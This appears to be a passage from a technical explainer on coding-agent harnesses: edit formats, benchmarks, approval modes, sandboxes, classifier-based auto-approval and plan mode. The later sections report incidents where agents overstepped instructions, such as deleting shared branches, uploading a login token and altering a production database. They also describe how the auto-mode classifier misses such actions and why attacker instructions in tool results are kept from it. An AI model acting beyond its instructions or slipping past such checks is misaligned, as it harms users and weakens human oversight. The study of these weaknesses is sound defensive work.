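4      user = get_user(id)
5      return user["name"]
6
7  def show_email(id):
8      user = get_user(id)
9      return user["email"]
```

The agent has to change lines 1, 4 and 8. Take only line 8, which must become `user = fetch_user(id, 5)`.

The simplest format is a whole-file rewrite. The model writes out all nine lines, including the new line 8, and the harness replaces the file. The model can't put the change in the wrong place, but it has to copy the other eight lines and may alter one by accident.

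A unified diff, the format that Git uses, marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. It also includes up to three unchanged lines on each side:

```diff
--- api.py
+++ api.py
@@ -5,5 +5,5 @@
     return user["name"]
 
 def show_email(id):
-    user = get_user(id)
+    user = fetch_user(id, 5)
     return user["email"]
```

The line that starts with `@@` shows that the section starts at line 5 and is five lines long, both before and after the change. The model has to write these numbers before the lines they describe.

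In search/replace, the model quotes the old text and then gives the new text. The shortest version would be this:

```text
SEARCH
    user = get_user(id)
REPLACE
    user = fetch_user(id, 5)
```

This edit fails because the quoted line occurs twice in the file. A strict harness rejects the edit and reports two matches. A lenient one changes the first match, line 4 in `show_name`, and reports success. The model can repair the edit by quoting one more line, because these two lines occur together only once:

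```text
SEARCH
def show_email(id):
    user = get_user(id)
REPLACE
def show_email(id):
    user = fetch_user(id, 5)
```

OpenAI's models use a format called V4A with a tool named `apply_patch`:

```text
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: api.py
@@ def show_email(id):
-    user = get_user(id)
+    user = fetch_user(id, 5)
     return user["email"]
*** End Patch
```

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes a patch format that looks like a unified diff but has no line numbers. The model should normally include three unchanged lines on each side of a change. If those lines don't identify where the change goes, it adds a line with `@@` and the name of the class or function.

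The guide's program for applying these patches makes each change at the first match after its current position. If the patch above contained only the minus line and the plus line, the program would change line 4 without warning. A patch that contained this short change twice would update both calls, because the second search starts after the first match.

A line-range edit is the shortest of all. The model names line 8 and gives the new text. This works only if the file hasn't changed since the model read it. If the agent has meanwhile added an import at the top, line 8 now contains `def show_email(id):`, and the edit overwrites it:

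```python
def show_name(id):
    user = get_user(id)
    return user["name"]

    user = fetch_user(id, 5)
    user = get_user(id)
    return user["email"]
```

The function `show_email` is gone, and its body is now unreachable code at the end of `show_name`. The file is still valid Python, so a syntax check would pass.

### Which formats models write correctly

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) compared three edit formats at Meta: unified diffs, search/replace and "line diffs", which list only the added and removed lines with their line numbers. The comparison used 210 test failures that engineers had already fixed, split equally among small fixes (under 10 lines), medium fixes and large fixes (over 40 lines). A Llama model turned each engineer's fix into written instructions, in a brief and a detailed version. The model being evaluated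 received the file and the instructions and wrote the edit in a single call. An edit succeeded if the failing test now passed.

| Model | Instructions | Unified diff | Line diff | Search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-405B | Brief | 26% | 20% | 42% |
| Llama-405B | Detailed | 30% | 26% | 53% |
| iCodeLlama-70B | Brief | 16% | 16% | 43% |
| iCodeLlama-70B | Detailed | 23% | 22% | 51% |

Meta trained iCodeLlama-70B to write search/replace, so only the unmodified Llama-405B gives a fair comparison. With detailed instructions, it solved about 48 more of the 210 tasks with search/replace than with unified diffs. Maddila and colleagues think search/replace is easier because both blocks contain ordinary code, like most of the model's training data, without plus or minus signs in front of the lines. Line diffs worked for changes of two or three lines, but in longer patches the model got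 the line numbers wrong.

In that experiment, a model could fail by misunderstanding the instructions or by writing the edit badly. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested only the second problem by giving the model both the old and the new code, so that it only had to write the difference between them, called a diff. The test used 1,000 real edits from open-source projects, 200 in each of five programming languages. A program applied the model's diff to the old code and compared the result with the new code. The table gives the share of exact matches, ignoring blank lines.

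| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |

Search/replace was best for every model except the smallest, which almost never got it right. Line numbers, often blamed for the weakness of unified diffs, can't fully explain it here, because the program ignored them unless it needed them to settle where a change belonged, and removing them from the format made the results worse. Familiarity may matter more, since none of these four models got more than 8% right when Glukhov and colleagues replaced the plus and minus signs with the words `ADD` and `DEL`.

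The gap between the formats was 32 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for the newer GPT-4.1. If that trend has continued, the choice of format matters less for the strongest models of late 2026. Some of these models edit files well using only a shell.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training removes the problem. They trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on the same edits written in different formats, and measured the average success rate on five sets of Python tasks:

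| Format | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rewrite of all the code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, with line numbers added to the code the model reads | 37.7% |
| Diff that quotes at least three unchanged lines and has no line numbers | 54.4% |
| Diff that replaces whole blocks, such as a loop | 56.0% |
| Diff that replaces whole functions | 57.3% |

The program that applied unified diffs relied on line numbers and didn't check the surrounding lines, so nearly every diff applied, but a linter showed that many had damaged the code. In the diffs with quoted lines, the model often quoted too little text to identify a single place, as in `api.py`.

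Replacing a whole function avoids both problems. To change line 8, the model would quote all three lines of `show_email` and then write the new version of the function. Cheng and colleagues think this works because a function is a natural unit of code, whereas the lines around a change are an arbitrary fragment.

But a format that can only replace functions cannot change the import in line 1, which is outside every function. Cheng and colleagues handle this by treating imports as separate blocks. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce a reported bug, uses search/replace instead because it can change any part of a file.

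### What each format costs

Output tokens take time and money, so a format that repeats less of the file is faster and cheaper. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, calculated the length of 97 known edits in each format. Of these, 31 were in prose documents and 66 in short Python and JavaScript functions. A program, rather than a model, converted each correct answer into each format, so the figures leave out any mistakes a model would make.

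The average edit took 274 tokens as a full rewrite, 68 as a unified diff and 48 as search/replace. Most of the saving came from the longer prose documents. For the Python functions, search/replace took 38 tokens, but a unified diff took 55 and a full rewrite 54, because the diff's extra lines cancel the saving in code this short.

Search/replace produced the wrong result in 11 of the 97 cases, including five of the 66 code edits. In all 11, the quoted text occurred more than once and the program changed the first match. The other formats produced no such errors. The unified diffs avoided them because their line numbers were always correct, which a model can't guarantee.

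Cheng and colleagues also trained models to choose between a diff and a full rewrite for each edit, depending on which would take fewer tokens. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, the model that chose between whole-function diffs and rewrites used 482 output tokens per task and had a success rate of 40.7%, while the model that always rewrote everything used 648 and had a success rate of 39.8%. Larger models given only a few examples in the prompt, without this training, chose badly.

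### Edits that land in the wrong place

When an edit fails with an error message, the agent can try again. A wrong edit that applies without an error is worse, because nothing prompts the agent to check it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) measured how often this happens with each edit format.

Althoubi made 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct final version of each file in advance. Althoubi then added or deleted lines above the edit, or changed the indentation, to simulate a file that had changed after the agent read it. Each attempt could succeed, fail with an error, or produce the wrong file without an error. The table covers the edits to changed files.

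| Format | Correct | Wrong without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Search/replace, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search/replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search/replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line range, after a shift of one line | 0% | 99.1% |

The range for unified diffs comes from running GNU patch, the standard program for applying them, with two settings that differ in how closely the surrounding lines must match. Exact search/replace often failed because a change in indentation is enough to prevent a match, but every failure produced an error. Edits by line range almost always overwrote the wrong lines. Even in unchanged files, edits that replaced a whole function by name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

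A harness can introduce silent errors into an otherwise safe format. When Althoubi let the program take the first of several matches, the silent error rate for exact search/replace rose from zero to 2.0%. Approximate matching became much worse for edits that changed two places at once, with silent errors in 39.3% of attempts.

Althoubi also built a stricter program that accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 attempts, but in changed files it completed only 51% of the single edits, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. The stricter program suits an agent that can read the file again and retry. Ordinary approximate matching makes more sense if tests are likely to catch a wrong edit.

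These percentages don't show how often agents make such mistakes in practice. Althoubi constructed the edits and the file changes, and the experiment included only nine edits by a real model, all of them valid. An agent that always rereads a file before editing it would rarely encounter shifted lines.

### Why many harnesses use string replacement

Rombaut found the same editing interface in five of the 13 open-source harnesses. The model supplies an old string and a new one, and the harness replaces the old string with the new one if it finds an exact match. OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Cline have similar tools. Rombaut argues that developers independently discovered that exact matching is more reliable than line numbers or unified diffs.

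The experiments above support this for large models, but training is probably part of the explanation. When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a diff without describing the format, it often wrote V4A, which OpenAI had trained it to use. Only 43% of its answers were readable as unified diffs, compared with 99% when the prompt described the format. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* strongly recommends its own version of `apply_patch` for the same reason. A developer may get the best results from the format that a model's maker chose, even if another format would be better for a model without that training.

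One of Rombaut's five is Codex CLI, whose `apply_patch` doesn't fit neatly under string replacement. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes the tool's output as "structured diffs", and Rombaut calls OpenCode's version of the tool a unified diff. The format uses a diff's plus and minus signs, but the harness finds the place to change by matching quoted text, as in search/replace. The matching matters more than the diff notation for the risk that Althoubi measured. Vaughan explains in *The V4A Diff Format* (2026) that OpenAI avoided line numbers because models often get them wrong, especially after earlier edits have moved the code.

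A single patch can also change `db.py`, `api.py` and `jobs.py` in one call, while Claude Code's editing tool needs a separate call for each place. According to *Chapter 6* of sugarforever's independent guide to the source code, Codex applies either the whole patch or none of it. With separate calls, a mistake in the text quoted for `jobs.py` leaves the other two files already changed.

Other formats still do better in some cases. Aider reported that switching from search/replace to unified diffs made a model's answers more useful and raised its benchmark scores. It now has 13 formats and chooses one to suit the model. OpenCode gives some models a string-replacement tool and others `apply_patch`. GPT-4.1 nano's results show why using one format for all models can be a mistake. Rewriting the whole file is also reasonable when the file is short or the change affects most of its lines.

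### A second model to merge the change

In 2024, Cursor divided each edit between two models. A strong model discussed the change with the user and wrote the new code, often only as a sketch with gaps for the unchanged parts. For `api.py`, the sketch might be:

```text
# ... existing code ...
def show_email(id):
    user = fetch_user(id, 5)
# ... existing code ...
```

A second, faster model received the sketch, the conversation and the current file, and wrote out the complete new file. Cursor called this step "fast apply".

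Cursor's *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*, from May 2024, explains why the second model rewrote the file instead of writing a diff. Models had probably trained on many more whole files than diffs, and they were bad at counting lines. Cursor also suggested that a longer answer lets a model do more computation to get the edit right. Most of the models it tried couldn't write accurate diffs. GPT-4 was also poor at rewriting, leaving out code and making unrelated changes such as deleting blank lines.

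To train the second model, Cursor started from real requests in which a user had selected some code and asked for a change. GPT-4 replied to each request, and a language model merged the reply into the file. Cursor added a smaller number of examples based on real merging requests and trained several open models on the mix. The best, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, did better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on about 450 edits to files of under 400 lines. Claude 3 Opus graded the results, which Cursor acknowledged probably favoured Claude models.

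### How speculative edits work

Rewriting a file is slow because a model normally needs one pass through its network for each token it writes. A 400-line file has about 4,000 tokens, so rewriting it takes about 4,000 passes, even if only one line changes.

However, a model can check many tokens in one pass if the server supplies a guess. The model computes which token it would have written at each position in the guess. The server keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, which are exactly what the model would have written by itself. In ordinary speculative decoding, a smaller model supplies the guesses. Cursor used the old file as the guess, since most of it would stay the same, and called the method speculative edits.

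For the change to line 8, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The server offers the old text of `api.py` as its guess.
2. The model agrees with everything up to `user = ` in line 8, where it would write `fetch_user` instead of `get_user`.
3. The server discards the rest of the guess, and the model writes `fetch_user(id, 5)` one token at a time.
4. The server offers line 9 of the old file as its next guess, and the model agrees.

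If a file has *N* tokens, *M* of them are new, and each guess contains *k* tokens, the model needs about

*M* + (*N* − *M*) / *k*

passes. With 4,000 tokens, 20 new ones and guesses of 50 tokens, that is about 100 passes instead of 4,000. The real gain is smaller, because a pass that checks 50 tokens takes longer than a pass that writes one. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Liu found that processing eight known tokens together was 6.8 times as fast as writing them one by one, and processing 512 together was 90.5 times as fast.

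Cursor's model reached about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly 13 times the speed of Llama 3 without speculative edits. At that speed, a 400-line file takes about four seconds. Cursor planned to extend the method to files of up to 2,500 lines.

### What became of the two-model method

The reasons for using a second model to apply edits have weakened since 2024. Companies now train their main models to write compact edits, as OpenAI did with `apply_patch`. In most of the harnesses that Rombaut compared, the main model writes the exact replacement text itself. A short search/replace edit needs few tokens, so a second model saves much less time.

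Meta still divided the work in 2025, but differently. The main model of its repair agent named a file and described the change in ordinary language. A second model received the code, the description and a summary of the work so far, and wrote a search/replace edit. The comparison of formats above tested this second step. With detailed instructions, Meta's specially trained 70-billion-parameter model solved 51% of the tasks, while a general model nearly six times its size solved 53%.

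Aider also has a two-model architect mode. The architect model describes the solution in ordinary language, and the editor model turns the description into edits in one of Aider's formats. For `api.py`, the architect might write that both calls need a five-second timeout and the import needs the new name, and the editor would produce the three edits. This lets a programmer combine a model that reasons well but makes mistakes in the edit format with one that follows the format reliably. It requires an extra model call, and the editor can turn the description into the wrong edits.

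Liu's *Copy-as-Decode* extends the idea behind speculative edits. The model writes an instruction to copy certain lines of the old file, and the server inserts them in one pass, without checking whether the model would have written the same text. Only about three-quarters of the tokens in Liu's corrected Python and JavaScript functions could come from copied lines, which limited the possible speedup to about 3.4 times for Python and 4.2 times for JavaScript. The method also depends on exact line numbers. Randomly moving the start and end of each copied range by up to one line reduced the share of correct results from 100% to 15%.

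### Checks before and after an edit

A search/replace edit must quote the existing text exactly, so the model needs the current text of the file. Fan and colleagues' harness enforces this by blocking edits to unread files, whereas a prompt reproduced in *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) only instructs the model to read the file first. If the quoted text is missing or occurs more than once, the model should read the file again and retry with a more precise quotation.

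Even under the stricter rule, the model may not have the file's current contents in its context window. Compaction may have removed them, or the programmer may have changed the file since the model read it. The harness still has to check that the quoted text matches the file when it applies the edit.

OpenAI tells developers to report every failed patch to the model with a short explanation, so that the model can read the file again or try a simpler change. When Agentless uses Anthropic's models, it instead answers every call to the editing tool with a message that the edit succeeded, and extracts the edits afterwards. This fits a design without an agent loop, but the model gets no error when the text it quoted doesn't match the file.

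Some harnesses also run a linter after each edit. SWE-agent discards an edit that introduces a serious error, which prevents one bad edit from leading to others. However, this can block a correct change that takes several steps. If the agent changes line 8 of `api.py` first, `fetch_user` is undefined because the import still refers to `get_user`. If it changes the import first, `get_user` is undefined in the two old calls. A linter that rejects undefined names would block either order, so the agent would have to change all three lines in one edit.

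Meta's agent avoids this problem by keeping the edit and adding the linter's messages to the prompt. Maddila and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback on 123 real test failures in 15 programming languages. In some versions, the agent could also run tests after its edits.

| Feedback during the task | Success rate | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 6.8 |
| Linters and similar tools | 34.1% | 8.4 |
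| Tests | 43.9% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 11.8 |

Linters helped the agent solve seven more tasks, and tests helped it solve 19 more. Tests alone and both together differed by only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Meta used both in production, partly because errors during a run fell from 1.0% to 0.2%.

Meta's agent ran the same tests that determined whether it had succeeded, so it gained more from testing than an agent could expect to on SWE-bench, where the deciding tests are hidden. This setup is realistic for repairing a known test failure. In the running example, however, the only test covers `db.py`, so an agent could not tell from the test results that an edit had deleted `show_email`.

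## How do ask, edit and agent modes differ, and what needs approval?

A harness that can change files and run commands needs rules for when it may do so without asking. Coding assistants group these rules into modes, which differ in which tools the model has, who chooses the files, what needs the user's consent, and when the assistant stops. The table shows these differences for Copilot in spring 2025, when VS Code's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025) put the three modes in one menu.

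| Setting | Ask | Edit | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None that change the project | File editing, but no terminal | Searching, file editing, terminal commands and MCP tools |
| Who chooses the files | The user, or Copilot uses the file on screen | The user, who can attach `#codebase` to let the model find them | The model |
| What needs consent | Nothing, because the user copies or applies any code | Each edit, which the user keeps or discards | Terminal commands and some tools; edits apply at once and the user reviews them later |
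| When it stops | After one answer | After one round of edits | When the task is complete or it needs the user |

To change `get_user` in ask mode, the programmer has to paste the new code into the four files. Edit mode doesn't update calls in files that the programmer didn't attach. In agent mode, Copilot looks for the calls itself but asks permission before running the tests. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* recommends ask or edit mode for targeted changes in a sensitive system, because agent mode may change files that the user meant to leave alone.

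Cursor's Chat, Composer and Agent roughly matched ask, edit and agent modes until Cursor merged them and made the agent the default. Claude Code has no mode in which the user picks the files, and its modes differ mostly in what needs approval. In Manual mode it asks before every edit and every command except harmless ones such as `cat`, which prints a file. Accept-edits mode stops asking about edits but still asks about commands. Auto mode leaves the decision to a second model, and bypass mode removes the prompts. Plan mode, which the next section covers, is the closest match to ask mode.

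### The rise and withdrawal of edit mode

Edit mode began as Copilot Edits, a multi-file tool that GitHub previewed in October 2024. Nikolic (2024) wrote in *Introducing Copilot Edits (preview)* that the tool worked because the user was in control, and that it didn't depend on a perfect model. Copilot added the files open in the editor to the working set, and the user could add others. It could propose new files but could not change existing files outside the set. Like Cursor's fast apply, it used a second, faster model to insert the edits into the files.

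Edit and agent modes began to converge after February 2025, when Nikolic advised keeping edit mode for well-defined tasks. In version 1.99, Microsoft started moving edit mode to the same kind of tool call that agent mode used for changing files. Users could switch modes mid-conversation, but edit mode lost some models that didn't yet work well with tools, including o3-mini.

Microsoft hid edit mode by default in VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), released on 4 March, saying that agent mode could do everything edit mode did, with better performance and reliability. Users could restore it with a setting. On 1 April, Microsoft announced in *Visual Studio Code 1.114* (2026) that it would remove edit mode completely in version 1.125.

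VS Code removed the setting one release late. The notes for *Visual Studio Code 1.125* (2026), dated 17 June, list no deprecated features, and the removal came a week later in *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026). As a result, edit mode now appears only for users whose organisation has disabled agent mode. GitHub now lists Copilot's modes as agent, plan and ask.

By then a mode was something users could write themselves. VS Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) renamed chat modes "custom agents". A custom agent is a text file that names the agent, lists its tools and gives it instructions. Version 1.110 turned ask mode into one as well, and Microsoft suggested that people who missed edit mode write their own version. A simple one might look like this:

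```text
---
name: edit-only
description: Edits the files that the user attaches
tools: ['search', 'edit']
---
Change only the files attached to the request.
```

The harness enforces the tool list, so this agent has no terminal. But the sentence about attached files is only an instruction, which the model might not follow. This file therefore doesn't restore the firm limit that the working set imposed in 2024.

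### Approval prompts and allowed commands

The simplest control is a prompt that shows the user the agent's proposed action and waits for an answer. In the eight-call run from the section on the agent loop, Copilot's 2025 rules would produce two prompts, one for each test run. Claude Code in Manual mode could produce ten, because it would also prompt for each of the eight edits.

Longer tasks have more interruptions. In tests by Visual Studio Magazine (2026) with Copilot's default approvals, the agent stopped for approval 9 times in one task and 13 times in another. Some stops were for fetching data from GitHub, and others came each time the agent checked a word count.

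Coding assistants can prompt less often by remembering approvals. In March 2025, VS Code could remember an approval for one session, one project or everywhere, but not for terminal commands. Its June 2025 release added automatic approval of selected terminal commands (VS Code, 2025). From its August 2025 release, however, Copilot's agent mode asked before editing certain sensitive files, according to GitHub (2025).

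A list of allowed commands only works if the harness can identify which commands a line contains. A shell lets users join several commands with symbols such as `&&` and `|`, so a permitted command can have a forbidden one attached. VS Code at first split the text wherever these symbols occurred, so it misread `echo "a|b|c"`, which prints text, as three commands. It also did not automatically approve anything with brackets or backticks, because they can contain further commands. The October 2025 release replaced the splitting with a parser that follows shell grammar, though it can still miss commands in shells whose grammar differs from the one it uses.

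Broad rules are a bigger problem. A rule that allows every `python` command allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. That figure includes 5% who allowed any command outright and another 43% whose rules for Python or similar programs amounted to the same thing. Even a rule that allows only the test command is broad, because an agent that can edit files without asking can write a test containing any code and then run it.

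Users can also write rules that forbid actions. Claude Code applies these deny rules in every mode, including bypass mode. Nobody can answer approval prompts during an unattended run, so if the run starts in Manual mode, Claude Code blocks any call that would need approval unless the user has set a rule or written a program to approve it.

### Sandboxes and containers

A sandbox limits what a command can do, regardless of the command's text. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for approval.

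| Sandbox mode | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reading files |
| `workspace-write` | Also editing files and running commands in the project folder and temporary folders, without network access by default |
| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox |

With the `on-request` policy, Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. The stricter `untrusted` policy lets it run only commands it recognizes as safe reads. With `never`, it doesn't ask and must stay within the sandbox. Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control and `read-only` for other folders.

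For the change to `get_user`, the recommended settings would work like this:

1. Codex edits `db.py`, `api.py` and `jobs.py` without asking, because they are in the project folder.
2. It runs the tests without asking. If a test needs a database on another computer, the connection fails, and Codex has to request network access.
3. If it wants to commit the change to the project's history, it has to ask again, because the sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only.

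The operating system enforces these limits. On macOS, Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which restricts the files a program can reach, and seccomp, which blocks certain requests to the operating system. Codex has its own sandbox for Windows.

Claude Code has a similar sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. If only files are restricted, an agent misled by an attacker could send out any secrets it can read. If only the network is restricted, the agent could change files outside the project and use them to escape. Inside Anthropic, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

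Not every sandbox applies both restrictions. VS Code's advice on secure development warns that Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the sandbox covers terminal commands and the programs they start, while Copilot's built-in tools run outside it and have their own permission checks.

A container isolates the agent more broadly by giving it a separate environment with its own files. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network to install software the project needs. Codex then removes any passwords and keys intended for setup, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. Developers can also run Codex in a container on their own computers, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in it, including the user's Codex login.

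Neither a sandbox nor a container protects the project from the agent, because the agent needs to change the project's files. An agent could delete uncommitted work in `db.py` without leaving its sandbox.

### Undo and its limits

From the start, Copilot's agent mode had a button for undoing the last edit. VS Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) added checkpoints, which let a user restore the project to an earlier point in the conversation. Visual Studio also has checkpoints, but Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode* notes that the agent there doesn't support undoing one step at a time.

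Undo works best for changes the agent makes with its editing tool. According to the same Microsoft guide, the editing tool in Visual Studio can only reach the open project, while terminal commands have all the permissions of Visual Studio. A checkpoint in the editor can't restore a row that a command deleted from a database on another machine. OpenAI advises users to start on a separate Git branch with no uncommitted changes and to commit often so they can go back in small steps.

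Checkpoints can't repair all the damage an agent does, as a case from Anthropic's internal incident log shows. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to an overeager model that went beyond the instruction. In other incidents in the log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic didn't say how many branches were lost or whether the user recovered them.

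Deleting branches on a server requires network access, so Codex would have asked for approval under its recommended settings. The user would then have had to notice that the command applied to the server. In response, Anthropic built a check that doesn't rely on the user noticing. It doesn't accept a vague request such as "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion. Anthropic later gave the check the state of the repository before any command that could discard uncommitted work.

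### Agents that approve their own actions

By 2026, all three of these products could run for long periods without asking the user. Since March 2025, Copilot has had an experimental setting that approves every tool. Version 1.110 added a command for it, `/yolo`, with a warning that the user loses the chance to cancel destructive actions. In its notes on the March 2026 releases, GitHub (2026) introduced three levels called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Bypass Approvals changes only what needs consent, while Autopilot also makes the agent retry after errors and continue until the task is complete. In Visual Studio Magazine's test, the two seemed much alike until the agent reached a question requiring a subjective decision.

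Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe. Reading, searching and editing inside the project need no check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or tool results, which could contain instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page.

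The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons only about the actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

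It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. The safety company Apollo Research later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

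Codex also has a reviewing model, but it relies first on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer replaces the user only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, and work inside the sandbox continues without review. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to stay in a sandbox, uses the reviewing model, and allows network connections only to expected destinations unless someone approves a new one.

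### Do users catch dangerous actions?

Permission prompts protect users only if they read them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most prompts. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they look harder at one large decision than at many small ones.

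Anthropic tested how closely people attend to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers had refused six of the commands it missed, and the other 110 got past both.

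The company that designed this experiment sells the product that the results favour. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. These factors less easily explain the decline during a session, which is what one would expect if frequent prompts wear down attention.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

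Without auto mode, most people would not be reviewing actions carefully anyway. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A classifier that misses some dangerous actions is clearly better than no check at all. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and its documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and VS Code.

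For a task like the change to `get_user`, a sandbox without network access and a clean Git branch offer more protection than approval prompts. The worst likely result is a broken project that the programmer can restore, and asking about each edit would mostly teach the programmer to click "approve". Prompts are much more useful when an agent can reach a production database or a shared server, because a sandbox that permits the connection can't distinguish a good command from a disastrous one. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Given how quickly the testers' attention declined, that advice is most likely to work if the harness prompts only for those few actions.

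## What happens in plan mode?

In plan mode, an agent investigates a task without changing the project, writes a plan and waits for the user to approve it. People also use the word "planning" for a workflow in the system prompt and for a to-do list, neither of which needs the user's approval.

The system prompt is the standing instructions a harness sends with every model call. It can prescribe an order of work, such as reading the relevant code, making the change and running the tests. Bui's OpenDev assembles its system prompt from sections, one of which contains workflow rules. Pi's system prompt has no such workflow and does little more than list four tools and explain when to use each one. Pi's developer, Zechner (2025), argues in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* that the strongest models have already learned in training how a coding agent works.

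A to-do list is a record that the agent keeps while it works. The model writes down the steps and marks each one as it finishes:

```text
[x] Change the function in db.py
[x] Update the import and both calls in api.py
[ ] Update the import and the call in jobs.py
[ ] Update the test and run the suite
```

OpenDev's check for unfinished items would stop an agent from ending its run here with `jobs.py` still broken, but only if the model had put `jobs.py` on the list. In Zechner's experience, to-do tools confuse models more than they help, so Pi doesn't include them. The model has to update the list as well as do the work, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Pi users who want a list can ask the agent to keep one in an ordinary file, `TODO.md`.

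### Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025

Armin Ronacher, a programmer who rarely used plan mode, studied Claude Code's implementation to find out what it added. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The user presses Shift+Tab, or the model calls a tool that has the same effect.
2. The harness adds a prompt that forbids edits, commits and anything else that changes the system. The one exception is a plan file. Further reminders follow during the session.
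3. The model works through four phases and writes its plan to the file.
4. The model calls an exit tool. The tool reads the plan from the file, displays it and asks the user to approve it.
5. Once the user approves, the agent starts work from the plan.

In the first of the four phases, "initial understanding", the model reads code and asks the user questions. In the design phase, it works out an approach, and the prompt encourages it to give sub-agents the relevant file names and constraints. During the review, it reads the most important files itself and compares the plan with the request. Then it writes the final plan, which should contain only the recommended approach and the paths of the main files to change.

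The plan is Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, and has no special structure. According to its description, the exit tool is only for tasks that require code, so a question about how the project works shouldn't end in a request for approval.

The model used the file-editing tool to write the plan, although Ronacher had expected the harness to make the tools read-only. Only an instruction limited editing, so a model that ignored it could have changed `db.py`. Ronacher usually gave the agent every permission in advance, so there would probably have been no approval prompt to stop it.

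### Instructions, blocked edits and missing tools

Claude Code's limit on edits is now firmer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. In those sessions, which are close to how Ronacher worked, the instruction may still be the only limit.

Shell commands need separate rules because they can change files as easily as editing tools can. While Claude Code is planning, auto mode's classifier reviews commands by default. If auto mode isn't available, the user has to approve any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only ones. Neither check applies in sessions with bypass mode available.

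Other products restrict shell commands less. xAI's *Plan Mode*, last updated in July 2026, explains that the company's agent rejects edits to any file except the plan file, even if the user has chosen to approve everything automatically. But shell commands follow the usual permission rules, so they can still write to files. The block on edits also doesn't apply to sub-agents.

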